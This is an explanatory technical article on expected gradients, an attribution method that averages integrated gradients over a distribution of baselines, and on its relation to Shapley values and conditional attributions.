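# Expected gradients: attributing a model's output against a distribution of baselines

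## What expected gradients computes and why one baseline may not be enough

Expected gradients (EG) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. It works on any model whose output has a gradient with respect to the input, which in practice mostly means neural networks. EG assigns a number to each feature of an input, such as each pixel in a photograph or each lab value in a patient's record. This number, called the feature's attribution, is its share of the model's output relative to some reference output. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced EG in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* as an extension of an older method, integrated gradients (IG). IG compares the input with one reference input, called the baseline, while EG compares it with many baselines from a probability distribution and averages the results.

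### Attribution relative to one baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which defines attribution relative to a baseline input. They reasoned that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome, usually implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. Most networks cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so the baseline has to represent the feature's absence. For image classifiers, they suggested an all-black image.

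A simpler candidate is the gradient of the output at the input, which needs no baseline. It fails wherever the output has gone flat, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit, although moving from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

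Integrated gradients gets around this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the output being explained, such as a classifier's score for one class, and $i$ is the feature. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The points in between are blends of the two (with images, a cross-fade). The integral is the average slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the attribution is this average multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, the change in the feature from baseline to input. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. The feature changes by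 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in output.

That the attributions add up to the change in output is no accident of the example. The property has a name, completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output as a function of position on the line. All features move at once as $\alpha$ grows, each at its own constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so

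$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the integrated gradients. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the derivation, the distance factor in the IG formula is the derivative of the path with respect to $\alpha$. Networks with ReLUs have kinks where no derivative exists, but this rarely matters because the argument only needs the chain rule to hold at almost every point of the line. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) states the condition this way.

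Completeness holds for every baseline, including unreasonable ones. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 2)$, where the output is 2. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets an attribution of 1. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 2. Both baselines have an output of 0 and both sets of attributions sum to 2, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either baseline. Kavak and Wachinger point out more generally that integrated gradients guarantees consistency along a given line, but not that the line starts in a sensible place.

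### Baseline blindness

In the calculation with the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature received zero attribution because its value was the same in the input and the baseline, which made the distance factor zero. Kavak and Wachinger call this baseline blindness. A finer approximation of the integral does not help, because the result is still multiplied by zero. A completeness check does not catch the problem either, because the other features' attributions still add up to the whole difference in output.

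Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the attribution map leaves out the black parts of the animal. If the baseline is a different colour, pixels of that colour get zero attribution instead. The same problem affects the empty space in images of handwritten digits. Erion and colleagues point to the gap at the top of a 4, which might turn the digit into a 9 if filled in. The gap is plausibly evidence for "4", but it gets no attribution because it is black.

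Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from health records and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With the common all-zeros baseline, integrated gradients assigns an attribution of exactly zero to a blood sugar of 0, although that value would be fatal and may be the main reason for the high predicted risk. For a healthy patient, the same baseline compares blood sugar with a lethal value. The attribution then partly reflects the fact that the patient is not dying of hypoglycaemia, which few people asking about a risk score want to know.

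Real data can have this structure. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) worked with oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet during swallowing. In some disorders the recording shows low intensities where the normal pressure wave should be. A zero baseline matches those low intensities, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes in the region a doctor would look at.

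Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to a feature at its baseline value, which is reasonable if that value means "absent". Sturmfels and colleagues accept this as part of what a baseline is for, and Sundararajan and colleagues accordingly advise choosing a baseline that has a near-zero score and carries no signal. But many features have no value that means "absent". Blood sugar has none, and black is a colour like any other. A zero attribution can then mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature happens to match the baseline, and a reader cannot tell which from the attribution alone.

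### How much the choice matters in practice

A test by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, suggests that the baseline affects the overall ranking of features, not just a few pixels. They ran integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier ResNet18 and changed only the baseline, which was an all-zeros image, an image filled with the mean value of each colour channel, or a blurred copy of the input. They scored the results with DiffID, which is an insertion score minus a deletion score, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. Insertion adds pixels in the same order and measures how fast confidence rises.

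The test also covered two methods that replace the straight line with another path. Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first. Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues propose, adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
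| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Plain integrated gradients scores almost twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a zero one. This change alone takes it more than three quarters of the way from 0.156 to the table's best score of 0.345, without any new path. No baseline is best for every method. Blur scores highest for integrated gradients, the mean image for Guided IG, and zero for Spectral IG. The results cover only one network and one metric, and any deletion test has to fill the removed pixels with something, which could favour baselines that resemble the filler. In these results, though, the choice of baseline has a large effect, on a par with the choice of method.

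### Averaging over a distribution of baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a baseline distribution $D$. Its definition is the average of integrated gradients over that distribution, where $p_D$ is the density of $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\, p_D(x')\, dx'$$

If $D$ gives equal weight to each of a finite set of stored inputs, the outer integral is the mean of the integrated gradients computed with each stored input as the baseline. In the example with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, a distribution that puts probability one half on each of $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ gives attributions of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

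This changes what it means for a feature to be absent. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the method as using the distribution itself as the baseline. A patient's unknown blood sugar could now be any value that occurs in $D$, as often as it occurs there, instead of always being 0. If $D$ consists of other patients' records, a patient with a blood sugar of 0 differs from nearly every baseline in that feature, so the feature can receive credit. How far averaging removes blindness depends on $D$, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether the method has only postponed the problem, since someone must now choose a distribution instead of a point.

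Sometimes a single baseline is the right choice. Expected gradients then reduces to integrated gradients, because $D$ puts all its weight on one input. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with forecasting exercises like those that banks carry out, where an analyst wants to know why the second run of a forecast differs from the first. The natural baseline is the first run. With a broader distribution, the attributions would explain the gap between the second run and an average reference forecast rather than the difference between the two runs.

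### One expectation instead of two integrals

Computing expected gradients directly from the definition takes many gradient calls, each of which evaluates the model's gradient at one point. With 100 baselines and 50 points on each line, a single explanation takes 5,000 calls.

Erion and colleagues avoid the nesting by treating the inner integral as an average too. The integral of a function from 0 to 1 equals the function's expected value at a position $\alpha$ that is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Both integrals are therefore expectations, and they merge into one:

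$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

An expectation invites sampling. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw baselines $x'$ from $D$ and, for each one, an independent position $\alpha$ uniformly from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair, compute the gradient of $f$ at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and multiply it, feature by feature, by $x - x'$.
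3. Average the products over all pairs.

One gradient call returns the slopes for all features, so $k$ pairs require $k$ gradient calls, however many features the input has. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that drawing the position and the baseline jointly gives an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) even from a single pair. The method therefore doesn't need gradients along the full line for each baseline. Each feature changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is exact at every point.

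An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in any one draw. In the earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the exact attributions are 1 and 1. A draw of $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 0.5 and 0.5, and a draw of $\alpha = 0.75$ gives 1.5 and 1.5. Neither pair sums to the output difference of 2, though their average does. Completeness holds exactly for the expectation but only approximately for a finite sample. Drawing the baseline at random adds more noise. Sturmfels and colleagues saw the effect on images, where expected gradients came less close to completeness than integrated gradients did with the same number of samples.

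### What the method was for

Expected gradients was originally meant for training models, which helps explain the sampling. Erion and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2019 and published the journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They studied attribution priors, which are penalties on a model's attributions that developers add to the training loss. One of their penalties, for example, pushes neighbouring pixels towards similar attributions. Applying such a penalty requires computing attributions at every training step.

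Integrated gradients is too slow to compute at every training step. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient calls per explanation, and Erion and colleagues cite an earlier project in which training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as standard training. Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients needed only one sample per input at each step ($k = 1$), which adds one gradient call per step. Each estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of batches, much as it does for the loss gradient in ordinary training.

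That result does not apply to explaining a single prediction after training, because there are no later batches to average out the noise. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for the attribution maps in their figures.

They also tested expected gradients as an explanation method, using 18 benchmark scores on synthetic data with correlated features. It beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18, but by small margins. For example, on the score that masks the features with the most positive attributions, it got 3.612 against 3.539 for integrated gradients. They report a p-value of 0.000072 from a binomial test, which treats the 18 scores as independent trials, but scores computed on the same synthetic data are unlikely to be independent.

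The main text of the journal version omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$ from the formula for integrated gradients, and completeness fails without it. The Methods section is the safer source for the formulas.

### Which guarantees survive the averaging

Integrated gradients owes much of its popularity to the axioms it satisfies. Sundararajan and colleagues took some of these from the economics of cost sharing, which also links the method to Shapley values. Most of the axioms also hold for expected gradients as long as the baseline distribution $D$ stays fixed.

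Completeness survives in a changed form. For each baseline the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so their averages sum to the average of that difference:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

If a model gives a patient a risk of 0.7 and the average risk over $D$ is 0.2, the attributions share out 0.5.

Expected gradients still satisfies linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. This holds for each baseline, and averaging preserves weighted sums. Expected gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal design. Their gradients are the same, so every term in the average is the same. A feature that the model does not use still gets zero attribution, because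 the slope in its direction is zero at every point of every line.

Keeping $D$ fixed matters most for linearity. If we choose baselines based on the model's output, for example by keeping only inputs with a score near zero, then two models and their weighted sum will generally have three different sets of baselines. The attributions for the weighted sum may then not equal the weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

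Under the symmetry axiom, two features should get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the input. Erion and colleagues list this among the properties of expected gradients. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which works out the axioms for baseline distributions, says that symmetry and completeness are among those that do not carry over directly and need restating. Symmetry needs restating because $D$ must also be symmetric in the two features. For example, with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the input $(1, 1)$ and $D$ concentrated entirely on $(1, 0)$, the attributions are 0 and 1, even though $f$ is symmetric.

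## What the average estimates: the link to Shapley values

Linearity, symmetry and zero credit for unused features are also axioms of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Software often labels the output of expected gradients as estimated Shapley values. That label is exact for some models, but for others the output differs from the Shapley values however many baselines one draws. The size of the difference depends on how the game assigns a payoff to each subset of features and on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input.

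### The Shapley value and three games

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(S)$ of every group $S$ of players. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and record how much the payoff rises when player $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

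The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all of his axioms.

To explain a model, one treats the features as players and the output as the payoff. But most models cannot run on a subset of their features, so someone has to decide what $v(S)$ means when some of them are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this choice undermines the appeal to uniqueness. The Shapley value is unique once the game is fixed, but different games give very different attributions for the same model and input. Three of their games matter here:

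| Game | Payoff $v(S)$ when the features in $S$ are present | Values of the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | $f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$ | Those of one baseline $x'$ |
| Random-baseline Shapley | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})\big]$ | Those of a random baseline from $D$ |
| Conditional-expectation Shapley | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$ | Those of random inputs from $D$ that match $x$ on the features in $S$ |

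Suppose a model predicts risk from age and blood pressure. The patient is 80, and only age is present. Baseline Shapley fills in one fixed blood pressure. Random-baseline Shapley fills in the blood pressures of patients of all ages, while conditional-expectation Shapley uses only those of other 80-year-olds.

The Shapley value is linear in $v$, so random-baseline Shapley is the average of Baseline Shapley over $D$. Expected gradients is the average of integrated gradients over $D$. The two averages are therefore equal whenever integrated gradients equals Baseline Shapley for each baseline.

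### Edges and diagonals

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Baseline Shapley follows the edges, changing one feature completely from its baseline value to its input value and then the other, and averages over the two possible orders. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, changing both features at once. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the diagonal a shortcut and warn that it can make individual features' attributions inaccurate.

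That criticism assumes that Baseline Shapley is the correct answer, but integrated gradients can also be derived from Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by splitting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. A random order of these players traces a staircase path from the baseline to the input. As $m$ grows, the staircases approach the straight line between them. If $f$ is smooth, the combined Shapley value of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradient. Economists call this limit the Aumann-Shapley method.

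Each method also has its own uniqueness theorem. Both methods satisfy linearity, symmetry, zero credit for unused features, and invariance to a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these four properties and *proportionality*, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the same four properties and *demand monotonicity*, which requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature in the input never lowers its attribution.

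Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate proportionality with $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input $(5, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ shows the opposite weakness. For the same input and baseline, $x_2$ is the smaller feature along the whole diagonal, so integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. If $x_2$ is raised from 1 to 6, the output rises to 5, but $x_1$ is now the smaller feature and receives the entire output, so the attribution of $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0. Baseline Shapley splits the output equally in both cases, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for the first case, but their own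 definition gives one half each.) Networks can easily contain such functions, since $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$.

### Why the two methods agree on multilinear models

A function is multilinear if it is a sum of terms in which each variable appears at most to the first power. For example, $3x_1 + x_1 x_2$ is multilinear and $x_1^2 x_2$ is not. On multilinear functions, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give identical results. The proof uses a construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses the same construction to estimate Shapley values.

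Let each player $j$ join the game independently with probability $p_j$. The expected payoff is

$$F(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)$$

This is the game's multilinear extension. It is defined on the unit cube, where every $p_j$ lies between 0 and 1. At a corner of the cube every $p_j$ is 0 or 1, so exactly one group $S$ joins and $F$ equals $v(S)$. Owen's theorem expresses the Shapley value as an integral along the main diagonal of the cube:

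$$\phi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

To see why, give every player an independent arrival time, uniformly random between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If player $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other player is already there with probability $t$, so the players already there are exactly the group $S$ with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$. Averaging the rise in payoff over all such groups, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected rise when $i$ arrives. Because $F$ is linear in $p_i$, this expected rise equals the slope of $F$ in $p_i$ at the point where every probability equals $t$.

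Averaging over $t$ gives the Shapley value because the integral of the group's probability over $t$ from 0 to 1 is $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, the weight in Shapley's formula.

Integrated gradients is also an integral along a diagonal. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, make this visible by rescaling the features. (Their co-author is the statistician Art Owen.) Let $z_j$ run from 0, where feature $j$ has its baseline value, to 1, where it has its input value, and write $g(z)$ for the model's output at that point:

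$$g(z) = f\big(x'_1 + z_1(x_1 - x'_1),\ \dots,\ x'_n + z_n(x_n - x'_n)\big)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ in $z_i$ is the slope of $f$ in feature $i$ multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha$$

This is Owen's formula with $g$ in place of $F$, so the two methods agree if $g$ and $F$ are the same function. $g$ and $F$ always agree at the corners of the cube. Setting $z_j = 1$ for the features in $S$ and $z_j = 0$ for the rest gives the mixed input $(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$, where the model's output is the Baseline Shapley payoff $v(S)$.

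Inside the cube, $F$ is multilinear by construction, but $g$ need not be. If $f$ is multilinear, $g$ is too, because shifting and rescaling a variable does not raise its power. A multilinear function's values at the corners determine its values everywhere inside the cube. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) derives this from the fact that the $2^n$ products in the formula for $F$ form a basis of the multilinear functions, with the corner values as coefficients. Since $g$ and $F$ agree at the corners, $g = F$, and every integrated gradient equals the corresponding Baseline Shapley value.

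The result saves a great deal of computation, because computing a Shapley value directly takes an evaluation for each of the $2^n$ groups, while integrated gradients uses only slopes along one line. The result depends on weighting all positions $\alpha$ equally. Liu, Parilina and Zhao note that evaluating the slope only at the midpoint, $\alpha = 1/2$, gives a different index, the Banzhaf value. For $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, the input $(1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros, the integral gives each feature 1/3, while the midpoint gives each feature 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

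The methods also agree on additive models, which have the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, where each $f_i$ is any smooth function. The slope in feature $i$ depends only on that feature, and integrating it gives $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. Switching feature $i$ from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ changes the output by the same amount, regardless of which features were switched before it. Since both methods are linear in $f$, they also agree on any sum of a multilinear and an additive function. For such models, expected gradients equals random-baseline Shapley for any baseline distribution.

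Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved this agreement. They also proved the converse, that if the two methods agree for every pair of baseline and input, $f$ must be the sum of a multilinear and an additive function. Linear regression meets this condition. Logistic regression meets it when $f$ is the log-odds, which are additive, but generally not when $f$ is the probability. Neural networks rarely meet it, because hidden units apply nonlinear functions to combinations of features.

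Hama and colleagues found further functions on which integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree for one pair of baseline and input. These are sums of products that apply the same one-variable function to each rescaled feature, such as $\cos(z_1)\cos(z_2)$. Symmetry forces both methods to split the credit equally. For $f = x_1^2 x_2^2$, both give one half to each feature between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Between $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, however, integrated gradients gives 17/6 and 7/6, while Baseline Shapley gives 5/2 and 3/2. Expected gradients averages over many baselines, so agreement at one of them does little to make the averages agree.

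### An example with two baselines

Suppose the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is either $(0, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, each with probability one half. The first function, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, is multilinear, so the methods should agree.

On the line from the baseline $(0, 0)$, both features equal $\alpha$ at position $\alpha$. The slope in each feature is the value of the other, also $\alpha$, which averages 1/2 over the line, so integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. Baseline Shapley does the same, because the output stays at 0 until the second feature is changed to its input value, and each feature is second in one of the two orders. From the baseline $(0, 1)$, only $x_1$ changes, so both methods give it the whole output of 1. The averages over the two baselines are 3/4 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$.

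Now square the first feature, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$. From $(0, 0)$, the slope in $x_1$ at position $\alpha$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3. The slope in $x_2$ is $x_1^2 = \alpha^2$, which averages 1/3. From $(0, 1)$, $x_1$ again gets everything. Baseline Shapley gives the same results as before:

| Function and baseline | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
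| $x_1 x_2$, from $(0,0)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $x_1 x_2$, from $(0,1)$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Average** | **3/4, 1/4** | **3/4, 1/4** |
| $x_1^2 x_2$, from $(0,0)$ | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$, from $(0,1)$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Average** | **5/6, 1/6** | **3/4, 1/4** |

The averages in the left column are the exact expected gradients, and those in the right column are the random-baseline Shapley values. Squaring $x_1$ leaves the right column unchanged because baseline Shapley evaluates the model only at the corners, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and so $x_1^2 = x_1$. Integrated gradients uses the slopes between the corners, where the two functions differ.

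As the number of samples grows, the expected gradients estimate for $x_1^2 x_2$ converges to 5/6 and 1/6, not to 3/4 and 1/4. A completeness check cannot detect the difference because both pairs sum to 1.

This affects how to interpret the output of SHAP, a Python library for explaining models. Its developers describe expected gradients as an adaptation of integrated gradients that makes them "approximate SHAP values", and they label the returned numbers "Estimated SHAP values". They also write, correctly, that the attributions converge to values with the right sum, but this doesn't determine how the sum is divided among the features. Unless the model is multilinear, additive or a sum of the two, the limit is generally an Aumann-Shapley average rather than random-baseline Shapley.

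The term "SHAP values" is ambiguous. The 2017 paper that introduced it defined the payoff by conditional expectation. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the 2017 paper's best-known algorithm, KernelSHAP, in practice fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. Anyone reporting expected gradients as SHAP values should therefore state both the game and the path.

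### How large the gap is on real networks

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) connects the two endpoints and makes it possible to measure the distance between them. The method puts the features in a random order and divides them into consecutive groups of $m$. The features in each group move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their input values, while the other groups stay fixed. Integrated gradients along that segment gives the group's attributions. Averaging these attributions over all orders gives Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley.

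With four features and $m = 2$, for example, one possible order is to move features 3 and 1 together and then features 2 and 4. If $m = 1$, only one feature moves at a time, its integrated gradient is the change in output, and the method is Baseline Shapley. If $m = n$, all features move at once and the method is integrated gradients. Schut and colleagues prove that every group size preserves eight axioms that both of these methods satisfy, including completeness, linearity and symmetry.

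Even a 28 × 28 pixel image has about $3.2 \times 10^{1930}$ possible orders, so the practical version samples them. Like expected gradients, it draws a random position on each segment instead of computing the full integral. Each sampled order then takes one gradient call per group, while the usual way of sampling Baseline Shapley takes $n + 1$ model evaluations. On ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet50, one order took about 696 seconds by the usual method and 0.23 seconds with eight groups.

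For 40 small images of clothing from the Fashion MNIST dataset, Schut and colleagues estimated Baseline Shapley with 10,000 sampled orders, enough for a nearly converged reference. They measured the squared error of other attribution maps relative to this reference, on a scale where a map of all zeros scores 1. With eight or more groups and as many samples, the error was close to zero. With a single group, which is integrated gradients, the error stayed above 1.1, worse than the map of all zeros.

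Squared error is a harsh measure because it penalises differences in scale as well as in ranking. The result also comes from one small network with single baselines, since a converged reference on ImageNet required too much computation. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that integrated gradients is a slightly noisy version of Baseline Shapley. Averaging over baselines could shrink the difference if the errors at different baselines cancel, but they are not mathematically guaranteed to.

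A large gap does not by itself show which method explains the network better. Schut and colleagues compared the methods with a deletion test (lower is better). Their method with eight groups scored 0.014 on ResNet50, against 0.060 for integrated gradients, and it also scored lower on the other two networks. But the test replaces some features with baseline values and leaves the rest in place, which creates the same kind of mixed input that Baseline Shapley evaluates, and it used the same baseline as the attributions.

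The ranking can reverse when the two baselines differ. When attributions were computed with a black baseline and tested by replacing pixels with white, integrated gradients scored 0.080 and the eight-group method scored 0.183. The advantage of moving towards Baseline Shapley therefore depends at least partly on using the same baseline for the test and the attribution.

Schut and colleagues used one baseline at a time, but their construction extends directly to a distribution of baselines. Averaging their attributions over $D$ would give random-baseline Shapley values for $m = 1$ and expected gradients for $m = n$. Someone who wants random-baseline Shapley values for a large network could use a moderate number of groups, though this would take more gradient calls per baseline.

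### Why expected gradients does not estimate the conditional game

Changing the path does not turn expected gradients into conditional-expectation Shapley, which is a different game. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two features. The output is $x_2^2$, the input is $(5, 5)$, and the data contain three combinations of values, where $\epsilon$ is a very small probability:

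| Probability | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output $x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is close to 2.5, so there is about 22.5 to divide between the features. In the conditional game, learning either that $x_1 = 5$ or that $x_2 = 5$ identifies the first row and raises the expected output to 25. Whichever feature is added first gets the full 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 11.25 on average, even though the model never uses one of them.

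Expected gradients gives the unused $x_1$ zero and $x_2$ the full 22.5. Random-baseline Shapley gives the same values because the model is additive. The conditional result differs only because its game treats correlation differently. Expected gradients draws baselines independently of the input, so information in $x_1$ about $x_2$ never enters the calculation.

If the features are independent under $D$, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest, so the conditional and random-baseline games coincide. Expected gradients then estimates the Shapley values of both, provided that the model is multilinear, additive or a sum of the two. Shuffling each column of the background dataset independently removes the dependence between features, but it also changes $D$ and therefore what the attributions estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi use $f = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1, 1)$ and baselines $(0,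 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, equally likely. The average output is 1/2, so expected gradients gives each feature 1/4. After shuffling, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average output is 1/4, and each feature gets 3/8.

### The dispute over conditioning

The main argument for conditioning is that it keeps the model on realistic inputs. Hama and colleagues, who prefer conditional methods, object that mixing features from two inputs can produce physically impossible combinations, for which the model's output may be meaningless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Changing the third feature alone breaks this relationship and produces a kind of input the model was never trained on. They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP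 generates, so that the explanations look fair.

Expected gradients avoids the corners of the cube, apart from the baseline and the input, but it still uses gradients at unrealistic points. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the third feature is the product of the first two. Let the input be $(2, 2, 4)$ and the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$. Halfway along the line between them, the features are $(1, 1, 2)$, although the third should be 1. Only the two ends of the line are realistic, but the gradients at the points between them still count towards the attribution.

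Conditioning can also reveal proxies. Suppose postcode and ethnicity are strongly correlated, and a lender's model takes both as inputs but uses only postcode. Expected gradients gives ethnicity zero credit. A conditional method can give it credit, which may be what an auditor looking for redlining wants. Hama and colleagues count this as a strength.

Sundararajan and Najmi see the same property as a danger. If a law requires a model to ignore a feature and the model does ignore it, a conditional attribution could still give the feature credit, wrongly suggesting that the model uses it. Part of the disagreement arises because the two methods address different questions. Expected gradients describes which features the model's output responds to, while the conditional game describes how informative each feature is about that output, directly or through other features. An auditor may need both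 kinds of information, which requires two separate attributions.

Conditioning is also difficult in practice. With continuous data, often no other row shares even one exact feature value with the input. Each feature then identifies the input by itself, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found a milder version of this problem with records from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, yet the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. Counting nearby values as matches makes the results less erratic, but the attributions then depend on how close a value must be to count. Alternatives that learn the conditional distributions add a second model, which may itself need explaining.

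Kumar and colleagues add that conditional attributions depend on whether the feature list includes redundant features. Suppose that knowing feature A alone raises the expected output by 6, knowing B alone also raises it by 6, and knowing both raises it by 18. The Shapley values are 9 and 9. Now list an exact copy of B as a third feature, C. A's value rises to 10, while B and C get 4 each, or 8 together, even though the model's predictions on real data are the same.

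Expected gradients passes this test. If C equals B in the input and in every baseline, it also equals B along every line between the input and a baseline. By the chain rule, the attributions of B and C then add up to what B would get if the model used B in place of C, and A's attribution does not change. This is an advantage of moving all features together. Random-baseline Shapley is not guaranteed to pass, because it evaluates inputs where B is present and C is absent.

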